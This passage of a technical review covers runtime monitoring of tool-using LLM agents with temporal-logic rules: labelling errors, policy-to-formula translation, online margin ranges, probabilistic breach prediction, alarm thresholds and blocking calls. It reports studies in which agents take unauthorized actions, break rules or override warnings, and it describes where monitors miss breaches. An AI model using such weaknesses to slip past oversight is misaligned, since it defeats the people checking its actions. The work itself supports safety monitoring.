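If a signal measures a quantity and every value is within e of the truth, the margin is also within e of the truth, because minimums and maximums never enlarge an error. But errors can add up while the signal is being computed. If the labeller can misread each refund by up to $10, the total after two refunds can be off by $20, and so can the margin of rule A, the $2,000 cap.

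Single mistakes can be much larger. The table shows three constructed errors in the refund run, where the agent paid $900 and then $1,040.

| Labelling error | Correct score | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Reads "$1,040" as $1 because of the comma | Rule A: $60 | Rule A: $1,099 |
| Records the second log entry at step 8 instead of step 11 | Rule C: 1 step of slack | Rule C: 4 steps of slack |
| Reports a read of order 2 at step 6 that never happened | Rule D: −1 | Rule D: +1 |

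The first two errors hide a near miss, and the third hides a violation.

Small random errors also push the score in a consistent direction. Suppose an agent makes 52 requests a minute throughout a 12-step run, with a limit of 60, so the true margin is 8. At each step, the labeller is equally likely to report 49, 52 or 55. "Always" scores the run by its worst step. The chance that at least one of the 12 steps reads 55 is 1 − (2/3)¹², so the monitor will report a margin of 5 about 99 percent of the time. "Eventually" scores the run by its best step, so errors make the agent look better.

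Even a 1 percent labelling error rate can be too high for a rule that covers every step, and longer runs make the problem worse. If a labeller wrongly reports a deletion at 1 percent of steps, independently each time, the rule "never delete a record" will appear broken in 11 percent of harmless 12-step runs and 63 percent of harmless 100-step runs.

Code should therefore extract anything already in a structured form, such as tool names, amounts, times and order numbers. This code needs testing too, because in the MonPoly study, the keyword "ack", meant to detect acknowledgements, also matched the names of tools for the messaging service Slack. Other keywords misclassified read-only tools as payments or approvals. Correcting both errors raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6 to 70.1 percent and reduced false alarms from 31.7 to 29.3 percent. Across four ways of grouping the tools, false alarms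 ranged from 26 to 44 percent.

When a model has to do the labelling, people can estimate its error rate by checking a sample of its labels. The monitor can then report a range, such as "$60, give or take $20". If the range includes zero, the verdict itself is uncertain.

### Drafting rules from ordinary language

Companies usually have policies in English and no one who writes temporal logic, so it is natural to ask a language model to find the rules in a document and write a first draft of the formulas.

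*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to list the rules stated explicitly in an agent's instructions and tool descriptions. For the airline tasks in τ²-bench, it found 68 rules about the agent's responses and 36 about the order of its actions. AgentPex keeps the rules in English, and language models score each run against them from 0 to 100. The scores therefore depend on the models' ability to follow events over time, which was unreliable for long or complex rules in the TRAC experiments.

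People checked ten of the extracted rules against the agent's instructions. Nine matched, and one had lost its condition. They also checked whether the rules covered ten passages from the instructions. Nine were covered, and the tenth concerned only text formatting. These results are good, though the sample is small, and a lost condition can be a serious error. If "cancel only within 24 hours, unless the airline cancelled the flight" loses its exception, the monitor will wrongly flag cancellations made after 24 hours when the airline had cancelled the flight.

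Extraction also finds every rule in the instructions, whether or not it matters. AgentPex found a procedural violation in 48 (83 percent) of the 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved a perfect outcome. But 449 of the model's 723 recorded violations were of one rule, which forbids messaging the user in the same turn as a tool call. Xiao and colleagues found that the same rule dominated their counts. Sharma and colleagues add that an instruction can appear in two groups of rules, so one mistake can count against the agent twice. Someone should remove the duplicates and connect each remaining rule to a harm before giving it any weight.

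Translation is less reliable than extraction. A well-formed formula can still refer to the wrong event, use the wrong deadline or apply a condition to the wrong part of the sentence. The best test is whether the formula is logically equivalent to a correct one, since this accepts different ways of writing the same rule.

By that test, *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports low accuracy even for its own specialised translator. *LTLGuard* (2026) more than doubled the accuracy of a small general model by restricting its output to valid grammar and showing it similar examples. In *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation* (2026), Ping, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned a very small model to write signal temporal logic for drones. Their test is stricter because the formula must match the reference exactly once the notation is standardised.

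| Study | Translator | Well formed | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five examples | 79.8% | 15.4% |
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | Specialised system | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| *LTLGuard* | Mistral-Nemo-12B alone | 51.4% | 31.4% |
| *LTLGuard* | Same model with grammar and examples | 92.8% | 67.1% |
| Ping and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B, prompted only | not given | 45.2% |
| Ping and colleagues | Same model after fine-tuning | not given | 98.0% |

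The range from 15 to 98 percent probably reflects the test sentences as much as the translators. Ping and colleagues trained and tested their model on one synthetic dataset, so the training data included thousands of sentences of the same type as the test sentences. A company's refund policy is unlikely to resemble them. The survey by Dantas and colleagues reports that, on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of translations into a planning language kept their meaning. None of these figures comes from policies for tool-using agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also dates from 2024, so current models may do considerably better.

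Having the model choose from known patterns instead of writing formulas freely can reduce errors. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to answer fixed questions about a robot's instructions, such as whether there is a place the robot must never enter and which place that is. A program puts the answers into ready-made formulas, so the output is always well formed. On one benchmark, the classifier made 3.6 times fewer errors than the best fine-tuned language model. A fixed list of questions cannot express rules that its designers did not anticipate, so the researchers built a second version that constructs the formula one level at a time. Many agent rules fit a few patterns, such as "never", "only after" and "within a deadline", so a short questionnaire could cover much of a company's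 policy.

Another check is to translate the formula back into English and compare it with the original sentence, though this can miss an error if the model makes the same mistake in both directions. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines this check with translating the original sentence several times to see whether the formulas agree, and refuses to answer when the result looks doubtful. For signal temporal logic, each check on its own was only moderately informative. Given a random pair of one wrong and one correct translation, back-translation ranked the wrong one as more suspicious about 63 percent of the time and repeated translation about 66 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

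A company may have only a few dozen rules, so a person can read every formula and run it on test cases like those in the refund example. A program can also check that at least one possible run follows the rule and at least one breaks it. This catches formulas that no agent could violate, but not formulas that never apply.

### Rules that a run keeps by default

A rule of the form "whenever p happens, q must follow" holds in every run where p never happens. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. In the AgentDojo replay, no run broke the rule against switching off protections, because the tasks included no tool that could switch one off.

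Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where to find particular functions and classes in 16 collections of Python code. They tested a grounding rule that a refusal passes because it contains nothing to check, and such passes can distort the result.

The models worked under default instructions and under strict ones, which told them to answer from retrieved evidence or refuse. The experiment produced 1,917 usable trajectories.

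| Model | Instructions | Passed the grounding rule | Passed and answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | default | 51.8% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | strict | 54.7% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | default | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | strict | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | default | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | strict | 13.1% | 3.4% |

Strict instructions made Gemma eight times better on the rule alone, but most of the gain came from answers that were not correct, mainly refusals. The smallest model passed the rule far more often than the others, although its answers were almost never both grounded and correct. Refusing can be right when evidence is missing, but it does not show that the agent supports its claims with evidence.

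The researchers also asked a language model to judge whether each answer had support in the trajectory. It accepted only 6.4 percent of answers, compared with 20.9 percent for the rule. The figures do not fit the researchers' conclusion that passing the rule is necessary but not sufficient for the judge to accept an answer. The two methods agreed on 77.6 percent of answers, which is possible only if the judge accepted some answers that the rule rejected. These would make up about 4 percent of all answers and more than half of those the judge accepted. The grounding rule may therefore have rejected some well-supported answers as well as accepting empty ones, perhaps because it looks for exact matches.

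The simplest remedy for vacuous satisfaction is to report how often a run triggered the rule. For "whenever p, then q", this is the number of times p happened. For the grounding rule, it is the number of answers with at least one name, path or number to check. Suppose 95 of 100 runs satisfy a rule about refunds, but 60 contain no refund. The agent satisfied the rule in 35 of the 40 runs where it applied, which is 87.5 percent rather than 95.

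Average margins should also include only runs that triggered the rule, and be reported with the number of those runs. A run with no refunds has a margin of $2,000 under rule A, the highest possible, so adding many such runs raises the average without making any refund safer. A separate measure of completed tasks will show whether the agent is avoiding situations that trigger the rule, which matters even more if the score later becomes a training reward.

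Counting how often an exception applied is also useful. Many actions triggered the approval rules in the AgentDojo replay, so a count of triggers alone would have made the rules appear to work. A count of approvals would have been zero in all 6,899 runs, showing that the rules were only detecting risky actions.

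## Running the monitor while the agent works

The scores discussed so far are for finished runs. To prevent a breach, an operator needs a score while the agent is still working. The margin then depends on steps that have not happened, so it is not yet a single number.

### The range of possible margins

*Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) scores a prefix with a range. The lower end is the smallest margin that any continuation of the run could produce, and the upper end is the largest. The usual recursion still works if each number is replaced by a pair. For a step the monitor has seen, both ends are the actual margin, and for an unseen step they are the lowest and highest margins possible there. "Always" takes the minimum of the lower ends and of the upper ends separately, "eventually" does the same with maximums, and "not" changes the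 signs and swaps the ends.

Suppose the agent in the constructed refund run can make at most three refunds per session, each of up to $1,500. After step 7 it has paid out $1,940 and has one refund left. The smallest margin so far under rule A, the $2,000 cap, is $60. At later steps the total will be between $1,940 and $3,440, so the margin will be between −$1,440 and $60. Taking the minimum of each of these bounds and the $60 so far gives the same range for the whole run.

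| Prefix | Refunds so far | Refunds left | Range for rule A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | $0 | 3 | −$2,500 to $2,000 |
| After step 3 | $900 | 2 | −$1,900 to $1,100 |
| After step 7 | $1,940 | 1 | −$1,440 to $60 |
| End of session | $1,940 | 0 | $60 to $60 |

The upper end depends on what the agent has already done. For an "always" rule it can never rise, so after step 7 nothing the agent does will bring the margin back above $60. The lower end depends on what we assume about the future. If we assumed no limit on the number or size of refunds, it would be minus infinity until the session ended, which would be useless to an operator. A limit that the refund tool enforces is a sound basis for the lower end, but the agent may ignore a limit that appears only in its instructions.

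The range also determines which of the three verdicts applies. A rule is broken if the upper end is negative, kept if the lower end is positive, and undecided if zero lies strictly between the two ends. In an example from *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023), the upper end for a speed rule is 0 at time 20, so no continuation can give a positive margin.

Time slack also has a range, and for a deadline the upper end works as a countdown. Under rule C, the agent had until step 12 to log its second refund. After step 7, the best slack it could still achieve was 4 steps. With no log entry, this fell to 3 after step 8, 2 after step 9 and 1 after step 10. An operator could have set the monitor to give a warning when this value reached 2.

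### Updating the range, and why the past is easier

For rule A, a monitor only has to store the smallest margin so far and the range still possible at later steps. Rules with deadlines need more bookkeeping. Deshmukh and colleagues' algorithm keeps a list of ranges for each part of the formula, with one entry for each step whose value still matters. A new observation narrows the entries whose time windows include it, and the algorithm updates the larger formula only when an entry changes. They used the algorithm to stop simulations of car systems as soon as the verdict was certain. In most experiments, this saved 10 to 20 percent of the simulation time and added less than 1 percent overhead.

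Rules about the past are easier to monitor because their value at each step depends only on the steps so far. With the past operator O ("once"), rule D becomes G(refund(o) → O read(o)). The monitor can compute a final value for each refund as soon as it happens, or even beforehand by appending the proposed call to the prefix and evaluating the rule.

Rule C depends on later steps, so its value for a refund at step 7 may not be settled until step 12. RTAMT, the library by Ničković and Yamaguchi, rewrites a formula with a bounded future window as a formula about the past and evaluates it when the window closes. Rule C becomes "if the agent issued a refund five steps ago, it has logged the refund since". The result is exact but arrives too late to prevent a missed deadline, so the countdown is more useful for warnings.

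Speed is unlikely to be a problem. With a window of 100 steps, RTAMT takes about 0.14 milliseconds per update in its C++ version and 0.23 in Python. The difference matters only for very large windows. At a million steps, C++ takes 0.046 seconds and Python takes 72. *SPECOLA*, which supports only past operators, lengthened the control loop of simulated robots by 17.6 percent on average. Most of that added time was spent reading the simulator's state (3.3 milliseconds per step) rather than evaluating the rules (0.49 milliseconds).

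### Estimating how likely a breach is

The range covers every possible continuation, however unlikely. After step 7 it is the same for an agent that is about to say goodbye and one that is about to pay another $1,000. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *PROBGUARD*, estimate the probability of a breach instead. Their monitor, ProbGuard, learns from earlier runs how the agent tends to move between situations:

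1. An expert defines the unsafe situation and a few yes-or-no facts that matter for it. For the rule "never leave the kitchen for more than 10 minutes with the stove on", these are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time is up.
2. A program reduces every step of the recorded runs to a combination of these facts, called a state.
3. The program counts how often the agent moved from each state to each other state and turns the counts into probabilities. In the stove example, the agent moved from "stove off, in the kitchen" to "stove on" in 31 of 184 cases, or 16.85 percent. For household agents, it adds one to the count of every move that is physically possible, so that a move missing from the data does not get a probability of zero. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.
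4. A model checker, which is a program that analyses such chains exactly, calculates the probability of never reaching the unsafe state from each state. For a rule with a deadline, the state also includes a countdown.
5. During a new run, the monitor looks up the current state and raises an alarm if the probability of staying safe is below a threshold θ. A higher θ therefore makes the monitor stricter.

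After an alarm, ProbGuard can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt. In one example, the probability of staying safe is 0.86, below the threshold of 0.9, so the agent receives a warning with the rule, the current state and the risky transition.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested both responses on a household agent built on GPT-4o-mini, learning each chain from 30 runs:

| Response | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
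|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented most unsafe runs, but it also kept the agent from doing most of its work. Warning the agent at that threshold led to fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping it at 0.5. With warnings, the agent also completed nearly as many tasks as when it was stopped at 0.3, with about half as many unsafe runs. How well warnings work depends on the agent's ability to correct itself, so the result may differ for newer models.

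A second test used Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. The test is still informative because it compares ProbGuard with REDriver, a monitor that raises an alarm when the margin falls below a threshold σ. The table gives the average warning time before a violation, in seconds.

| Scenario and rule | ProbGuard, θ = 0.3 | ProbGuard, θ = 0.7 | REDriver, σ = 0.4 | REDriver, σ = 1.2 |
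|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop for a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 0 | 15.84 |
| 2. Stop for a red light | 13.41 | 13.41 | 0 | 3.30 |
| 3. No collision | 0.34 | 23.87 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| 4. Stop for a red light | 0.01 | 15.15 | 0 | 3.53 |
| 5. Stop for a red light | 6.22 | 21.06 | 4.08 | 8.04 |
| 6. No collision | 12.57 | 38.66 | 0.58 | 1.71 |
| 7. Yield in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.77 |

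The long warnings at θ = 0.7 are of little use because ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe run at that threshold. The false-alarm rate was 75 percent at 0.5 and zero at 0.3, but at 0.3 three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. Compared with ProbGuard at 0.3, REDriver at σ = 1.2 gave a longer warning in three scenarios, the same in two and a shorter one in two. This is a closer result than Wang, Poskitt and colleagues suggest when they conclude that ProbGuard predicts violations earlier than REDriver. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for REDriver, so neither monitor is clearly better.

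Their other objection to margins is stronger. REDriver applies one threshold to speeds, distances and yes-or-no signals, which have different units, while a probability always runs from 0 to 1. But a probability is only as accurate as the model used to compute it. Guaranteeing with 95 percent confidence that the household estimates are within 0.1 of the truth would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs, not 30. The guarantee would also hold only if the chosen facts capture everything relevant about the past. For the refund agent, a chain that recorded only the number of refunds would be in the same state whether those refunds totaled $20 or $1,940. Adding "less than one ordinary refund left under the cap" to the facts would let the chain use the margin as well.

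### Sampling the agent's next steps

A monitor can also predict breaches without training data by asking the agent's own model what it would do next. The predictive version of TRAC, the system by Alamdari and colleagues, generates several possible continuations of the run at every step, each three steps long. It labels them, checks them against the formula and takes the share that break the rule as the risk. If the risk reaches a threshold, TRAC intervenes in one of three ways:

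- resampling: generate five candidate outputs and use the one with the fewest predicted violations;
- prompting: add the part of the rule that the agent still has to satisfy, in English, and tell the agent to double-check;
- substitution: take the next output from a copy of the model whose only instruction is to follow the rules, with no mention of the task.

The researchers tried these interventions on several models in the truck, cooking and science environments, with 40 runs for each method. In every combination of model and environment, at least one intervention led to fewer violations than the baseline. The agents' rewards for completing tasks did not fall significantly. This matters most for substitution, because a model with no task could avoid violations by doing nothing useful. The paper reports that the size of the improvement varied by model and environment, but it shows the rates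 and rewards in charts and lists no before-and-after figures. The best of three interventions will often look good partly by chance, and an operator would have to choose one in advance.

This kind of prediction has two drawbacks for agents that call tools. First, sampling five continuations of three steps each would add 15 model calls for every step the agent takes. Second, TRAC fills the later steps of a continuation with empty inputs, so the sampled agent continues without seeing any tool results. If the refund agent's next move depends on the contents of an order page, the continuation has to proceed without them. Sampling can't use the real tools when they pay out money, so accurate sampling would need a simulated copy of them.

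### Choosing an alarm threshold

Whether the monitor uses a margin or a probability, someone has to decide when it raises an alarm. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, test a simple way to do this with a stated error rate. The monitor raises an alarm the first time a score falls below a threshold λ. To choose λ, take n labelled safe runs and calculate, for each candidate threshold, the share R of these runs that would have triggered an alarm. Then use the largest threshold for which

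(n/(n + 1)) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the acceptable rate of false alarms. This method, conformal risk control, keeps the average false-alarm rate for new runs at or below ε, provided that they come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. The extra 1/(n + 1) allows for the limited number of runs.

Suppose a company has 99 harmless sessions of its refund agent and accepts false alarms in 5 percent of harmless sessions. The formula allows four of the 99 to trigger an alarm, so the company finds the smallest margin under rule A in each session and sets the threshold at the fifth lowest of these. If that is $85, the refund run triggers an alarm after step 7, when its margin falls to $60. With fewer than 19 harmless sessions, no threshold could meet the 5 percent target.

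The 5 percent applies to whole sessions, however many steps they have, because the calculation uses each run's lowest score. It holds on average over possible sets of labelled runs, so one unlucky set could give a higher rate. A stricter version of the method keeps the rate below ε with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent, but usually needs more runs. Neither version limits how many violations the monitor misses, which requires a separate calibration on labelled unsafe runs. These are usually scarcer.

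Schirmer and colleagues compared both versions with the e-valuator, a more complex monitor that learns a separate statistical model for each step. The tests used solutions to mathematics problems and conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, with another model scoring each step. No test used an agent with tools. The single threshold kept false alarms within the target and was broadly competitive at detecting bad outputs, although the e-valuator found more in some tests. The single threshold also raised alarms earlier, about halfway through the solution on the mathematics problems.

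The quality of the score mattered more than the method. The monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs when the scoring model had been trained for the task, but fewer than 80 percent when it was a general safety model. At a false-alarm target of 30 percent, they caught over 90 percent of wrong mathematics answers with the scoring model, but about 50 percent when the generating model's own confidence was used instead.

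Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that one fixed threshold ignores how scores change over a run, and they suggest separate thresholds for each step as future work. A fixed threshold is a problem for rule A because the room under the cap can only shrink, so a margin of $85 is much more worrying at step 2 than at the last step.

A temporal rule can itself specify how long a limit may be exceeded. *SPECOLA* monitored the force on robots that had to press a stove button, with a limit of 140 newtons. Of the successful runs, 42 of 49 by one robot policy and 47 of 50 by another exceeded the limit, mostly for an instant. A revised rule allowed up to 280 newtons if the force fell below 140 again within half a second, and only 15 and 12 of these runs, respectively, violated the revised rule. Because the formula included the duration, the monitor could still use a single threshold on the margin.

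Conformal methods can also put an error bound on a forecast. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues note that other researchers have combined these methods with monitoring to predict a system's future states. If a forecast of a signal is within e of the truth at every future step in 95 percent of runs, the forecast margin is also within e of the true margin in those runs, for the same reason as with labelling errors. Suppose a company forecasts that total refunds will reach $1,700, with an error bound of $400. The forecast margin is $300, but the true margin could be as low as −$100, so the monitor would raise an alarm. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the low end is negative would miss a breach in at most 5 percent of all runs.

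### Blocking calls and stopping runs

Elkoussy and Perez tested what happens when a monitor enforces rules on agents. Before each tool call, their monitor adds the call to the prefix and checks whether any rule is now certainly broken. It can enforce a rule such as "never call this tool", but not "eventually call this tool", which stays undecided until the run ends. They compared three settings:

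- baseline: the agent runs freely and the monitor scores the finished run;
- block-and-warn: the monitor blocks a violating call and sends a warning, but lets the call through if the agent immediately repeats it with the same arguments;
- soft-block: the monitor blocks violating calls without this override and ends the run after repeated violations of the same rule.

Seven models each attempted 360 runs per setting, using artificial arithmetic tools. The first three numeric columns give the compliance score, which is the weighted share of rules kept, and the last three give the share of correct answers.

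| Model | Compliance, baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block | Correct, baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
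| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |

Block-and-warn improved compliance in five of the seven models. The paper also reports that it raised accuracy by an average of about 2 percentage points, but this was due to large gains in two models. The other five became less accurate, by 2.5 to 23 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost the most, probably because it had been reaching correct answers in ways the rules did not allow. Each task's rules came from a single correct sequence of calls, so some blocked calls may have been harmless.

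Soft-block, the setting that forces the agent to terminate, often had the worst results. The paper describes it as worst for four of the seven models, but its tables show it as worst for three by compliance and five by accuracy. Once the monitor stops an agent, the agent can't recover from its mistake or complete the remaining required steps.

The agents rarely overrode a warning by repeating the blocked call. They did so after about 4 percent of warnings about arguments and about 1 percent or less of warnings about other kinds of rule. Accepting warnings did not always help. Gemma-4-26B accounted for roughly three quarters of the interventions over arguments and the order of calls, but its accuracy fell slightly.

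Stopping an agent could do more harm when its tools are real, because it can leave a transaction half finished. If a monitor had ended the refund run at step 8 because of the unread order, the agent would never have logged the $1,040 refund. The run would then have broken a second rule, and the company's log would have understated its payments by more than half.

### Log, warn, block or ask

These experiments suggest matching the response to the rule and to how certain the breach is. Logging is the safest way to begin, because it does not change what the agent does and it records the runs needed for calibration. Once a monitor starts blocking calls, its records no longer show how the affected runs would have ended without the block.

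A warning suits a predicted breach, because the prediction may be wrong. In the household tests, warning the agent preserved far more of its work than stopping it at the same threshold. Blocking a call suits a breach that is certain before the call runs, especially if the agent can easily correct the problem. Ending the run makes sense only if continuing is more dangerous than leaving the work unfinished.

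For the refund agent, this could give the following policy:

| Rule | Response |
|---|---|
| A: refunds of at most $2,000 | Block a refund that would exceed the cap. Ask a person when the room left falls below the calibrated threshold. |
| B: at most 60 requests a minute | Delay the next request until the rate falls. |
| C: log each refund within 5 steps | Warn when 2 steps remain. At the last step, block every call except the log entry. |
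| D: read each order before refunding it | Block the refund and tell the agent to read the order. |

At step 7, the monitor would have blocked the $1,040 refund until the agent had read order 2. The refund would then have gone through and left $60 under the cap, and the monitor would have alerted a person.

Elkoussy and Perez list escalation to a person as a possible response, but neither their paper nor ProbGuard nor TRAC tests it. Whether it is practical may depend on how many sessions people must review. Suppose 10 of a company's 1,000 daily sessions are heading for a breach, and the monitor catches 8 of them but also flags 5 percent of the harmless sessions. People would review about 58 sessions a day, about 50 of them harmless. Reviewers who see that many false alarms may start approving everything, so the company might ask a person only about actions it cannot undo.

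## Testing whether small margins predict violations

A company that counts near misses usually assumes that agents with many small margins are also more likely to break the rule. If so, the company can use the count to find risky agents before they do damage, but otherwise it will focus on the wrong agents.

The formula cannot guarantee that the assumption holds. A margin of $60 under rule A, the $2,000 refund cap, describes a single run and doesn't show how often the agent's other runs reach higher totals.

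In a constructed example, one agent checks the total before each refund and declines any refund that would exceed the cap, so it often finishes within $100 of the cap but never crosses it. A second agent never checks the total. Most of its sessions end with a total near $500, but one in 200 exceeds the cap. The second agent has the larger average margin, even though it is the only one that breaks the rule.

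### A test on held-out violations

The margin of a finished run already contains the verdict, because a negative margin means a broken rule. Using it to "predict" violations in the same run would give a perfect and meaningless result. A fair test has to predict later steps of the same run, or other runs by the same agent on similar tasks. It could go as follows:

1. Run each agent several times on each task, with a monitor that only logs.
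2. To predict later steps, compute the margin at a fixed step, such as step 5, and leave out runs that have already broken the rule. "Halfway through" won't work, because nobody knows the final length while the agent is running.
3. To predict other runs, compute margins on half of the runs, leave out any that broke the rule, and count violations in the other half.
4. Measure ranking with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with a violation had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen case without one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
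5. Measure calibration by converting margins to probabilities on one part of the data and comparing them with how often violations occur in the rest. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the two. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1).
6. Compare the margin with predictors that ignore it, such as the task's past violation rate, the name of the model and the number of steps so far.
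7. Repeat the test on models and tasks that played no part in fitting the probabilities.

### Ranking tasks and ranking runs

A predictor can reach a high AUROC by identifying risky tasks, even if it can't tell which runs of a task will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two coding tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs, but 0.50 among runs of the same task.

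They found the same pattern in about 80,000 runs by three Llama models. A predictor given only each model's failure rate on each task had an AUROC of 0.945 overall and 0.50 within tasks. Predictors that used data from the run reached 0.517 within tasks after two turns and 0.653 after twenty. In a second set of 67,000 runs by another model, these predictors stayed at chance through turn twenty.

The model's identity can have a similar effect. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) compared runs by seven models on the same software issues. Among runs on the same issue, the model's overall failure rate predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.72, while predictors based on the run itself reached about 0.61. These predictors had mostly learned to identify the model, so when the weaker of two models succeeded and the stronger one failed, they ranked the pair correctly only 42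 percent of the time.

Both studies concern failed tasks rather than broken rules. A margin may do better than their predictors because it measures the quantity that the rule limits.

The kind of ranking that matters depends on how the score will be used. A company choosing which agents or tasks to review can use a score that only identifies risky groups. A monitor that interrupts a run needs to separate good and bad runs of the same task. In simulations with a fixed computing budget, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that stopping runs early increased the number of solved tasks only once the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

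The within-task test also needs many runs. Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks ten times each and breaks the rule in two runs of every task. By their formula for chance variation, the test would reliably detect only a within-task AUROC of about 0.65 or more with these 200 runs. Tasks on which the agent always or never breaks the rule contribute nothing to the test.

### Lost constraints and unauthorized actions

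*MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on actual violations. The study gave teams of agents 600 office tasks in which the user reserved certain actions, such as issuing a payment, for later approval. A run counted as losing this restriction if a handoff between agents weakened or dropped it before it reached the agent doing the work. The run was a near miss if it lost the restriction but no agent took a reserved action. Near misses in this "lost safeguard" sense have no margin, but they rely on the same assumption.

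Across forty combinations of five models and eight team structures, the rates of constraint loss and unauthorized action were mildly anticorrelated (r = −0.26). Correlations calculated separately for each model from the published rates are very different:

| Model | Runs that lost the constraint | Runs with an unauthorized action | Correlation across eight structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.5–2.7% | 0.8–15.3% | +0.98 |
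| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.2–12.8% | 1.2–26.2% | +0.88 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.2–1.7% | 0.2–33.5% | +0.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.0–2.5% | 0.0–23.0% | −0.27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.0–63.5% | 0.0–1.5% | −0.54 |

The overall result depends on GPT-5.6 Sol, which lost the constraint far more often than the other models but rarely went on to violate it. Without Sol, the correlation is +0.38. Each model has only eight points, each a rate for a whole group of runs, so the data can't show whether the runs that lost the constraint were the ones with violations. The evidence shows that comparing near-miss rates across models can be misleading, but near misses may still be useful.

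Another experiment helps explain why Sol's near misses were harmless. The researchers kept Sol as the lead agent but had Nano do the delegated work. The table gives averages over the four structures with supervisors.

| Team | Lost the constraint | Unauthorized action |
|---|---|---|
| Sol only | 46.5% | 1.0% |
| Sol leading Nano | 50.9% | 24.9% |
| Nano only | 1.7% | 9.4% |

Sol's restraint when doing the work had been a barrier to violations. Replacing the workers removed it, and violations became about 25 times as common even though the rate of constraint loss barely changed. Lost constraints may therefore predict violations only while the barriers between them stay the same, so a company should repeat the test whenever it changes one.

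### Restarting the run to estimate danger

Violations by a careful agent may be too rare to test whether small margins predict them. Shen, Tang and colleagues describe a method that could provide more data in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026). They reconstructed the state of a coding agent's environment at several points in a failed run, restarted the agent many times from each point, and measured how often it succeeded. The success rate from each point is the value of that prefix, meaning the run up to that point.

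The same method could test whether small margins predict violations. Someone could restart the refund agent 50 times from its state after step 7, using simulated payments, and count how many continuations exceed the cap. If 10 do, the estimated risk is 20 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 11 to 33 percent. The margin measures danger only if prefixes with smaller margins have higher risks than prefixes of the same task with larger margins.

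The coding results suggest two ways a margin could miss danger. One is that danger often builds up gradually, which a margin that keeps only the worst step would capture poorly. Shen and colleagues call a failure a "cliff" if a single step accounts for at least half of the lost chance of success, and "erosion" otherwise. Of one agent's 47 failed runs, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosion. For a second agent, the numbers were 20 and 40.

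Danger can also grow while the measured quantity stays the same. In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop came at or before the agent's first edit, usually when the agent read something and adopted a wrong diagnosis. Rule A's margin would not change at such a step, because reading an order does not alter the refund total. Spending caps may differ from coding failures here, since one large refund can cause a breach on its own.

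The study also gives a reason not to validate a margin against opinions about which steps look dangerous. Four language models marked the first mistake in each failed run, but at 64 of the 95 marked steps the researchers tested, the chance of success did not drop.

Restarts require a lot of computation. Each run took 331 continuations on average, including about 55 used only to test the models' labels. The researchers could exactly reproduce only 70 of the 94 runs they tried, even though coding environments are relatively easy to copy.

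### Good calibration with weak ranking

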